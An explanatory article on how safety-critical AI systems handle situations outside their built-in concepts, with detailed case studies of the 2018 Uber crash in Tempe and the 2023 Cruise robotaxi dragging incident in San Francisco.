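# Unknown unknowns in safety-critical AI: what a system should do when a situation lies outside its concepts

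## What a system's built-in concepts are, and what lies outside them

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people, damage property or harm the environment. Examples include aircraft flight controls, reactor shutdown systems, ventilators and car brakes. Engineers increasingly build such systems with components that learn from data. Each system works from a limited description of the world, made up of categories (vehicle, pedestrian), variables (position, speed) and rules that connect them. These are its built-in concepts, whether a programmer wrote them or training produced them. A system that operates among people and weather will eventually meet a situation that its concepts cannot describe correctly. Its designers must decide beforehand what it should do then, without knowing what the situation will be.

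As a driverless car approaches a crossing, its software reduces the raw measurements from its cameras and laser scanner to a short list: a bus ahead, moving at 6 metres per second; a pedestrian on the kerb, standing still; a traffic light, red. One rule gives the pedestrian some chance of stepping out, and another stops the car at the line. Everything the car does next depends on that list. If the pedestrian is waving because a power cable has fallen across the road, and the software has no entry for waving or for cables, neither fact affects the driving. In a learned component, the training examples take the place of a written specification, according to the US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Nobody can collect an example of every possible input, so that specification is always incomplete.

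Suppose a parked van hides part of the pavement. The software cannot detect anyone behind it, but it has the category "pedestrian", so it can assign a probability, say 3%, that somebody will walk out, and slow the car accordingly. This is a known unknown, a gap in the information about something the system can represent. An unknown unknown is a condition that matters for safety but that neither the system nor its designers have represented, so nobody has assigned it a probability. Something can lie outside the system's concepts without being an unknown unknown. For example, engineers may know that mattresses fall off lorries and still ship a classifier with no label for one. Because they know about the hazard, they can test for it and add a rule such as "brake for anything solid". They cannot test for an unknown unknown or write a rule with it in mind.

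Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous at a news briefing in February 2002. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) opens its outline of the field with his words, but traces the problem of safe AI back to Alan Turing in the early 1950s. In Rueß and Burton's account, traditional safety engineering rests on assumptions that limit the unknown: a responsible human can take over, the machine behaves deterministically and so can be tested systematically, the operating context is well defined, and the specification is complete before the system is switched on. Autonomy undermines all of these. An emergency braking system has to act faster than a person can react, so the driver cannot serve as a fallback. An open road also produces conditions that were previously unknown or even unknowable. Rueß and Burton call the resulting gaps in the specification "ontological"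 uncertainties, which means roughly that the designers were wrong about what kinds of thing exist.

Carmakers have tried to make driving a bounded environment again by collecting scenarios on a very large scale, which Rueß and Burton compare to laying a "digital rail". This is expensive, and they see no clear way to tell when the collection is big enough. One fatal crash they cite resulted from a combination of four ordinary factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car.

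### Three ways of being outside

A system may have the right concept for an object but fail to recognize it because it looks different. A stop sign covered in snow is still a stop sign, for example, but the system may miss it. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines this case through the training data. Write x for the sensor input, y for its correct label and P for how often each occurs in training. In a covariate corner case, P(x) ≈ 0 while P(y) > 0, which means the training data contains many examples of the label but none that look like this image. Engineers can fix this by adding data. Once the training set includes snowy images, snow is no longer a corner case.

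Alternatively, the thing may belong to a kind that the system has never represented, in which case P(y) ≈ 0. Schmidt and colleagues give the example of an aeroplane, for a system trained on street images that contain none. The picture as a whole looks normal, and the problem is confined to one patch.

In the remaining case, every part of the scene is familiar but the combination means something new. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) gives the examples of a truck transporting a traffic light and a billboard with a stop sign in its artwork. Even if the perception system labels both objects correctly, the car can still do the wrong thing. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 112 such scenarios, 42 of them derived from documented incidents. A car may overreact, braking hard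 for brake lights on a video screen, or underreact, driving over a charged fire hose that it takes for flat debris. The catalogue gives a right and a wrong response for each scenario, because how odd a scene looks does not determine what the car should do.

From here on, "semantic anomaly" means this last kind. Usage in the literature varies; Schmidt and colleagues use "semantic corner case" mainly for new kinds of object. Their definition counts a known object in a strange place as a corner case only if the model is sensitive to location. This is awkward because the billboard may still stop a car whose model isn't. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) ranks the kinds by how hard they are to detect. Changes of weather or place rank below unknown objects, which rank below odd combinations in a single image, and patterns that unfold over several images rank highest.

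### Why a closed list of labels has no "none of these"

Consider a classifier with three labels: vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian. For each object it computes a raw score per label, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 give

e⁴ = 54.6, e¹ = 2.7, e⁰ = 1.0, total 58.3

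and so the output is about 94% vehicle, 5% cyclist and 2% pedestrian (the sum is 101 only through rounding). Now put a mattress on the road, and suppose that its bulk and straight edges happen to produce the same three scores. The output is again 94% vehicle. The formula distributes the whole 100% among the labels on the list, and there is nowhere else for any of it to go.

Scores of −6, −9 and −10 might well indicate that the object resembles nothing on the list, but they also come out as 94%, 5% and 2%, because the division preserves only the differences between scores. Equal scores give each label a third, which is also the right output for a distant figure that is certainly one of the three but too blurred to identify. So the percentages can express doubt only about which label on the list applies, not about whether any of them does. Doubt about whether any label applies is a form of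 epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge rather than from chance in the world. The National Academies recommend estimating epistemic uncertainty separately, for instance with an ensemble of models.

Adding a fourth label, "other", helps only with inputs roughly similar to the label's training examples. If those examples are mattresses, ladders and dead deer, "other" becomes one more category with a typical look. The National Academies call collecting novel inputs paradoxical, because engineers who have such inputs will usually want to train on them, and then they are no longer novel. Novelty detection, which means judging whether an input differs from everything in the training data, has the same difficulty and is never perfect.

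### Where the standards draw the line

Developers limit a system's exposure to unforeseen situations by restricting the conditions in which it may operate. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions they designed it for, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day for a driving system. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) gives the example of a system that drives only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic, in fair weather and with good lane markings.

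A system can encounter something outside its concepts while well inside this domain, such as a mattress on a dry freeway at noon. The National Academies describe roads, hospitals and similar settings as open worlds, in which any system will encounter novel objects even within its domain. Detecting when a system has left its domain is also difficult, since a learned fog detector, for example, will sometimes miss fog. Older definitions of safety could rely on a human operator to keep the system within its limits, such as a pilot who declines to fly into a storm. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a driverless car has to enforce its own limits and also needs an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event suddenly puts it outside its domain.

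ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), is the standard that comes closest to the problem of missing concepts. It covers harm that occurs although nothing has broken. In one of its examples, a system cannot appropriately process an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it, even though every component works. The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know of them. The examples in this table are illustrative, and those in the right-hand column hold only until somebody records the first instance.

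| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | A pedestrian waits at a lit crossing | A carnival float stands in a side street, and the car would pass it safely |
| **Hazardous** | Low sun blinds the camera | A fire hose lies across the lane, and the car would drive over it |

Development aims to shrink the bottom row. Engineers redesign the system against the hazards they know and search for others with long road tests and simulation. Unknown unknowns are in the bottom right, and it is hard to tell when that area has become small enough. Koopman and Widen object that the standard presumes developers can write a complete enough specification before deployment. The National Academies give a reason to share this concern. Tests of novelty detection assume that the novelties engineers already have are representative of future ones, and nobody can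 check that assumption before the system is in use. ISO partly accepted this point in the 2022 edition, which added a clause on the period after release. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), developers must define a process for monitoring their vehicles in the field.

### Stopping, and systems that cannot stop

A system's fallback is the behaviour it switches to when it cannot or should not carry on. J3016 names two triggers for it, a relevant system failure and an exit from the operational design domain, and the mattress is neither. ISO's wording is wider and includes the detection of a "functional insufficiency", which would cover a missing concept if something detects it.

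A car's fallback usually aims for the minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the circumstances, the car may stop in its lane, pull out of traffic or drive back to the depot. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) finds this too lenient, because if the minimal risk condition is whatever the car can manage at the time, the car always achieves it and the term no longer distinguishes good designs from bad ones. Suppose that a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, and the car stops in a live lane because it cannot tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. That may be the best *attainable* condition, but the automated driving system has still failed to reach the *expected* condition, which was the shoulder, given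 what the road and the rest of the vehicle allowed. A missing concept can leave an undamaged car in the same position, because software that misreads a scene may also misjudge where it is safe to stop.

Stopping also affects other people. Koopman and Widen point out that a robotaxi that immobilises itself to avoid a crash can hold up an ambulance or a fire engine. The San Francisco fire department had reported 74 incidents of various kinds in which robotaxis interfered with its work.

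Some machines, such as a factory robot behind a lockout, are safe once they stop, and engineers call them fail-safe. A ventilator, a flight control system or an astronaut's life support has no such safe state, so it must be fail-operational, meaning it keeps performing its essential function in some reduced form. Cars fall in between, since they can stop safely almost anywhere but not on a level crossing. One common design for fail-operational systems, which Rueß and Burton describe, pairs the learned controller with a simpler conventional one and adds a run-time monitor, a separate component that checks each proposed action and switches to the simpler controller when a safety condition fails. The monitor also has built-in concepts, so it will not switch controllers in response to a hazard that none of its conditions cover.

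### Notice, retreat, report

No rule can prescribe the correct response to a situation that nobody has described. Designers can still ask a system to notice that something is wrong, retreat to a state that is safe under many different explanations, and report to people who can extend its concepts. None of these steps depends on a correct description of the situation. The National Academies similarly require systems in open worlds to detect novelty and respond appropriately, and to be part of an "outer loop" in which engineers characterise each novelty, collect data on it and retrain the system.

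An example in J3016 shows all three. A driverless car detects an object in its lane that appears too large to drive over, and it stops. A remote assistant, a person who advises the car from a distance without driving it, looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. This does not change the car's concepts, so it will stop for the next bag too unless somebody also passes the case to the engineers.

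A detector sensitive enough to catch every unfamiliar situation also raises false alarms, and a car that stops for odd shadows is a hazard to the traffic behind it. But a car can respond cautiously without stopping. When the vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies suggest slowing down and moving closer for a better view, and giving a wide margin to anything novel that looks capable of moving. In 2018, a test car in Tempe, Arizona, did roughly the opposite with an object it could not identify.

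Whether a report helps engineers notice an object outside the system's concepts depends on what data the system sends. If the system classifies a mattress as a vehicle and logs only "vehicle, 94%", an engineer reading the log has no reason to suspect a mistake. The camera image might reveal it.

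## Tempe, 2018: a test car that treated an unidentified object as harmless

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) described her death as the first recorded one involving a self-driving vehicle. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

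The car was inside its operational design domain. The road was dry and lit, the 45 mph speed limit was also the system's maximum, and Uber's cars had driven the same mapped route about 50,000 times. The system logged no faults. So neither of J3016's triggers for a fallback was present.

### The last six seconds

The software labeled every object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant an unknown object. Unlike the three-label classifier described earlier, it could therefore express "none of these". It then predicted the object's path from a goal typical of the label, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle, and from the tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already detected the object. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded this history and treated the object as if it had just appeared.

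| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar, from here on) | Static | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the next lane | None |
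| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering plan no longer works; braking suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppression ends; alert sounds; gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

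The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had started to slow down before the emergency only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

When the radar first detected her, Herzberg was in the part of the road where two left-turn lanes begin to form. By 3.9 seconds before impact she had entered the lane next to the car's, and by 1.5 seconds she was partly in front of the car. These positions alone showed something crossing the road at walking pace. But the software treated her as a series of new objects and split the positions among them, so it never had more than a moment of movement to extrapolate from.

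### Why "other" meant "stationary"

The software gave objects labelled "other" no goal, because nobody can say where an unknown object is heading. It then assumed these objects would stay where they were, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. The system had detected that an object fitted none of its categories, but it responded with the least cautious assumption available.

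Suppose the software had instead assumed that an unidentified object could move in any direction at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walk. The car was 5.2 seconds away when the lidar first produced the label "other". In that time the object could have moved about 8 metres, far enough to reach the car's lane, so the car would have had a reason to slow down. But the same rule would make a car slow down for every unidentified bin or shrub within 8 metres of its lane, so engineers are reluctant to adopt it. Uber's maps offered a partial solution. They recorded the fixed objects along the route, so an object in the middle of the road that was missing from the map had presumably moved there.

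A second rule gave a pedestrian away from a crosswalk no explicit goal, so the software did not consider crossing the road there as one of the person's possible intentions. It might still have predicted a midblock crossing from the person's observed velocity if it had continually classified the person as a pedestrian, according to the NTSB report's description of the design and NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation. Many accounts go further than these descriptions. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the system could not classify anything as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. One sentence in the NTSB report encourages that reading, since it attributes the missing label to the absence of a crosswalk.

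So the car could have predicted Herzberg's path, but only if it had labelled her correctly and kept that label for long enough. A stable wrong label might not have helped. Each time "vehicle" or "bicycle" lasted for a few tenths of a second, the software combined the usual goal of that type of object with the short tracking history and predicted that she would travel along the lane. The label may have kept changing partly because a person wheeling a bicycle has features of two categories.

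Herzberg's crossing was not an unknown unknown, because Uber's designers already had the concept of a jaywalker. Uber trained its operators with motorised dummies that simulated jaywalking pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they met real ones during tests. But the designers had not included jaywalking among the goals the software could assign to a pedestrian. The NTSB concluded that, because the software would sometimes misidentify people, Uber should have anticipated the risk and added further layers of protection.

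### How much room the car had

At 44 mph the car was moving at about 19.7 metres per second. Uber capped its automatic braking at 7 m/s². For a speed v and a constant deceleration a, the stopping distance is

v² / 2a = 19.7² / (2 × 7) ≈ 28 metres.

The car was about 107 metres (350 feet) from Herzberg when it first detected her. On these figures, it could have started braking as late as about 1.4 seconds before impact and still stopped in time.

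This calculation assumes that full braking starts at once. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 m/s³, so reaching 7 m/s² took 1.4 seconds. The car would travel about 41 metres before stopping, 25 of them during that build-up. To stop completely before impact, it therefore had to start braking roughly 2.1 seconds beforehand. At that point the software classified Herzberg as a bicycle travelling along the next lane, which did not require braking.

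More importantly, the calculation leaves out the decision to brake. The car had plenty of distance to stop 5.6 seconds before impact, but Herzberg was not yet in its lane, so the software had to predict that she would enter it. The calculation is also stricter than necessary, because the car did not have to stop. Slowing down would have given her more time to walk clear.

### Suppressed braking and disabled braking

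The software recognised a conflict 1.2 seconds before impact, when, judging from the recorded speeds, the car had about 22 metres left in which to stop. Stopping in that distance required braking at more than 8 m/s², which exceeded Uber's cap, and the software treated any such case as an emergency. In an emergency, it withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms, in which the car would make an extreme manoeuvre to avoid something that did not exist.

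False alarms do cause harm. The robotaxi company Zoox reported to the US road safety regulator that one of its test cars wrongly predicted a collision in San Francisco in April 2024 and braked unnecessarily hard, and a motorcycle hit it from behind. But at Tempe the car travelled about 19 of the 22 metres during the one-second check. After the check, Uber's software braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

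The reduction in severity depends on how quickly the car is allowed to increase its braking. If it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact within its existing limits, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 35 mph. With the build-up limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at roughly 23 mph. Both estimates assume that the brakes followed commands exactly and that she was still in the car's path.

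The Volvo came with its own collision warning and emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving. According to Uber and Volvo, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, using 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. In 17 of them the car slowed enough for her to get past, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. The simulation came from the manufacturer and assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, got a broadly similar result on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The NTSB found that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

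Volvo's system also had a limited list of categories. Its value was that it detected objects itself and so did not depend on the labels that were failing in Uber's software. Some developers now deliberately build in this separation. Zoox's robotaxis have a collision checker with its own perception that can block the main system's planned path, according to The Next Web (2026).

### The operator as the fallback

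The remaining safeguard was the operator. Uber's procedures required her to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and up again about 1 second before it. NTSB found that the system alerted her 0.2 seconds before impact, a second after suppression began. IEEE Spectrum had the alert coming when suppression began, but NTSB found no alert at that point.

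An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Investigators estimated that such a driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, after allowing for the bend before the crash site, where drivers tend not to look beyond their own lane. The tablet on the dashboard would not have helped, because it showed the route and the car's movement but not the changing labels.

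People are poor at supervising a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse at it as the machine improves. Researchers call this automation complacency. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. During the fatal trip, she spent 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards her phone. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash, and nothing happened. A person serving as the fallback is likely to be least attentive after a long run without trouble, which may well be when an unforeseen situation arises.

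Uber had also weakened the arrangement in the autumn of 2017, when it cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Previously, one person watched the road and the other recorded unusual events for the engineers. Giving both jobs to one person allowed Uber to run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people. To log an event, Uber's remaining operator had to look away from the road, and nobody else was in the car to watch it.

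Uber had reason to doubt that its operators were watching. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it used video from cameras inside the cars to catch 18 of them breaking its phone policy. Yet supervisors rarely reviewed the footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's. Uber's test division had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

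The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing factors, and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, according to Ryan's *What's my role?* (2024), a study of responsibility for AI systems. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, BusinessLIVE reported.

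### What Uber changed

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It put two people back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and then kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It also removed the one-second suppression, and the car would now brake hard even if that could only soften a collision. Uber reported no rise in false alarms, though a car has more time to check a hazard at 25 mph than at 45.

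Two further changes affected prediction. The software now treated crossing midblock as a possible goal for a pedestrian, which helps only once it has classified the object as a pedestrian. It also kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, which matters more for unforeseen objects because a record of movement is useful whatever the object is.

At the NTSB's request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, at a distance of about 88 metres, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The result is encouraging for this crash, but Uber already knew about the crash when it changed the software. The new software also labelled her correctly, so the test gives little indication of what it would do with an object it could not label.

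Uber's researchers were working on that problem too. *Identifying Unknown Instances for Autonomous Driving* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2019) separated detecting an object from identifying it. Its network converts each lidar point into a set of numbers, and training makes these similar for points on the same object. The network compares each point's numbers with typical values for the known objects and surfaces in the scene, and marks the point as unknown if none match closely enough. It then groups neighbouring unknown points into separate objects.

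The network scored 66.0 out of 100 on a measure that combines finding unknown objects with outlining them accurately, compared with 62.7 for the best alternative tested. It scored 62.5 on a collection of rarer scenes. According to *Open-Set LiDAR Panoptic Segmentation Guided by Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (2025), most models that divide lidar scenes into objects still assumed a closed list of classes. Even a perfect version of the network would supply only an unknown object's location and outline, so the driving software would still need a rule for how that object might move.

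## San Francisco, 2023: a robotaxi whose move to the kerb dragged a pedestrian

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet (6 metres) further with her underneath. The car had nobody on board and belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors. Unlike Uber's software at Tempe, which had withheld braking until it was too late, Cruise's software detected the collision and started a fallback move to the kerb, which almost certainly made the woman's injuries worse.

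Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) released both reports together, after blacking out parts of Exponent's. The safety engineer Koopman (2024) combined them into one timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

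### Two collisions in three seconds

The robotaxi and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light, with the robotaxi in the right-hand lane. When the light changed, both drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A woman entered the crosswalk against the signal, crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her at about 22 mph without braking, and later fled. The impact carried her over the bonnet and roof and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. She landed about 6.5 metres ahead of the robotaxi, which hit her 0.78 seconds later at 18.6 mph.

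The robotaxi's software correctly tracked the pedestrian and the Nissan until the Nissan struck her. Exponent found that the paths the software predicted for them were consistent with a collision, but the software checked those paths only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own route. It did not check whether two other road users might hit each other, so it never predicted that she might come back into the robotaxi's lane. According to Koopman, Cruise staff later called it "unrealistic" to expect the software to track a pedestrian through such an impact.

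The pedestrian landed 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, and Exponent calculated that it could have avoided her only by starting to brake by then. It started 0.25 seconds before impact. Exponent doubts that the robotaxi could have avoided her even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, and thinks that a human driver would probably have hit her too. The doubt about the robotaxi is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, so software that braked within two seconds of the first collision would have stopped short of her. Koopman adds that the robotaxi had accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be clear in time.

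### How the software chose to pull over

After a collision, the software either kept the car where it had stopped or pulled it over out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on what the car had hit, which part of the car had hit it and how severe the impact seemed. The software pulled the car over "in many cases".

The software first divided objects into two groups, one for motor vehicles and other large objects and one for people and small objects. It put anything it could not identify in the group with people. This cautious assumption, which Uber's software lacked at Tempe, worked. The software last classified the woman as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact, but Exponent found that losing that classification did not affect what the car did after the collision.

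To locate her, the software also looked up where nearby objects had been just before the impact. By then she was lying so close to the car that its lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed put. For a side impact, the software chose a milder "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the lane nearest the kerb.

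The car was already in that lane, but Cruise's map labelled the lane's edge wrongly, so the software rejected the position and looked for another. The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second before it set off again.

| What the software had to establish | Actual situation | What the software used |
|---|---|---|
| Type of object | Pedestrian | Unidentified, so treated as a person |
| Her position | In front of the car, then under it | Beside the car |
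| Point of impact | Front | Side |
| The car's position | Outermost lane | Not an acceptable place to stop |

If the software had recognised a frontal impact, the car would have stayed where it was. It would probably also have stayed there if its map had been correct, because it was already where the manoeuvre was meant to take it.

A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time the car was moving. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Traction control also activated because her body was resisting the car's motion. Neither signal changed the plan, and the car reached 7.7 mph.

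The car stopped because its left rear wheel was no longer turning in step with the others. Luu, who published detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, writes that the software took this for a failed wheel-speed sensor. Otherwise, the car could have driven up to 100 feet. The diagnosis was wrong, but stopping would have been right for almost anything caught under the car. Spacecraft engineers deliberately rely on fallbacks that need no diagnosis.

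### A fallback that relied on the same picture

Pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car or against it. Cruise's software assessed this using the same object tracks and map it used for normal driving. Those tracks are least reliable just after a collision, when the object that was hit has moved unexpectedly and may be too close for the sensors to detect. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident, so a monitor that checked only for broken components would have detected no problem before the car moved again.

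A fallback adds less protection when the error that caused a collision also affects the choice of fallback. Suppose a car has one collision per million miles and chooses the wrong fallback one time in a thousand. If these errors are independent, the car will choose the wrong fallback after a collision once per billion miles. But if many of the collisions happen because the software has lost track of something, the same error can also lead it to choose the wrong fallback, and wrong choices will be much more common.

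Exponent says that an attentive human driver would have been aware of "an impact of some sort" and would not have driven on without investigating. "An impact of some sort" is much vaguer than the description Cruise's software attempted, but it was accurate and enough to act on.

Koopman argues from this accident that a minimal risk condition, or stable stop, is an inadequate goal in complex situations. Despite its name, it does not guarantee the lowest possible risk. The term describes where the car ends up, and in San Francisco the car dragged the pedestrian on its way there. Koopman would require the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be underneath the car, to be unambiguous before the car moves at all.

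He suggests two ways to get closer to this. The software could keep treating a pedestrian it has just lost track of as probably still nearby. That would have helped here, but it works only for people the software has already recognised. The car could also wait briefly after any collision until a remote assistant has looked at the scene. This does not depend on the software's description. Cruise's assistants connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

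It is less clear that the assistants would have understood what they saw. In notes from Cruise's review, one assistant recalled seeing the woman flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Yet 20 minutes after the crash, Cruise's incident team rated it as minor, a rating that Koopman says was based on the assistants' description. Still, if a car waits for permission to move, its assistants don't have to diagnose the situation correctly straight away, as long as they don't send the car forward by mistake.

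### Why a car should sometimes move

A car that stays in a live lane can cause another crash. About half of US states require drivers to move their cars out of the traffic lanes after a minor crash without injuries, according to the Federal Highway Administration's guidance *Traffic Incident Management*. The agency's older *Traffic Incident Management Quick Clearance Laws* cites a five-year study in North Carolina in which drivers struck 1,300 abandoned vehicles, with 47 fatal crashes. These figures show that a stationary car is a hazard, though they probably overstate the danger of a short stop because abandoned vehicles may stand for hours.

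Cruise's cars had blocked streets and emergency crews in San Francisco, and Koopman suggests that the resulting criticism may also have encouraged its engineers to get cars out of the way quickly. *Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Immediate Post-Crash Behaviors and Interactions* (2025), guidance from the industry group AVSC, covers the dangers of both further injuries to those involved in a crash and secondary crashes.

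However, the state laws apply only when nobody is hurt, and a human driver can get out and check. The risk from a stationary car grows with every minute it blocks the lane, but a person underneath can be seriously injured as soon as the car moves. Suppose that driving off with someone underneath is, on average, 1,000 times as harmful as blocking the lane for one more minute. Waiting that minute is then better whenever the chance that someone is there exceeds 1 in 1,000. The chance is surely well above that when a car on a 25 mph street has just hit something its own software treats as a possible person. The threshold would be higher on a fast road at night, where a minute in the lane is much more dangerous.

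### What Cruise told the regulators

The remote assistants had evidence of the dragging that night, but Quinn Emanuel found no sign that Cruise questioned them until weeks later. A contractor at the scene also photographed a trail of blood that night, which showed how far the car had moved. An engineer worked out what had happened from the remote assistance data and told colleagues at 3:45 the next morning. The full 45-second video had been ready since 2:14, but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until 6:28.

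By the time Cruise met the regulators that morning, more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging. Cruise planned to play the video and let it "speak for itself". An unreliable internet connection disrupted the video in the meetings with the mayor's office, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. In the one meeting where the video played properly, city officials noticed the dragging and asked about it. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

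Accounts of the DMV meeting conflict. According to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage ended when the car first stopped, and officials learned of the second movement from another agency. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably tried to play the whole video, but it could not establish which version Cruise had used and did not interview the regulators. It found no proof that Cruise had set out to deceive them. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Smith judges the company's treatment of the public more harshly. Cruise's executives chose not to correct their press statement after learning of the dragging, and Smith concludes that the deception became intentional at some point.

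Cruise's managers were concentrating on press reports that wrongly blamed the robotaxi for the first collision, which the Nissan's driver had caused. But the pull-over came from Cruise's own design and could recur in its other cars. According to Luu, safety and engineering staff asked at midday on 3 October whether to ground the fleet, and the chief executive and chief operating officer said no. The cars kept driving with the same logic for another three weeks.

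On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists the vehicles' unsafe behaviour and the misrepresentation of safety information among the grounds. Two days later Cruise paused driverless operations everywhere. Koopman thinks the failure to disclose the dragging contributed more to this than the accident itself.

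### The recall

On 2 November, Cruise filed a recall (NHTSA number 23E-086) covering all 950 copies of its driverless software. Cruise described the defect as a tendency to pull over when the car should stay still, which could occur after the car hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. From past driving data and simulations, the company estimated that such a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. For a fleet of 950 cars each driving 100 miles a day, that would be once every 15 weeks at the high end of the risk and once in just under three years at the low end.

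Cruise reported that with the updated software the car would have remained stationary on 2 October, but its filing did not explain how. Better tracking of people close to the car would prevent a repeat of this accident, while a rule to stay still whenever the point of impact is in doubt would also cover collisions that nobody at Cruise had thought of. Driverless service gave little opportunity to find out which approach the update used. When NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, it noted in its *ODI Resume* (2025) that Cruise had ceased operations.

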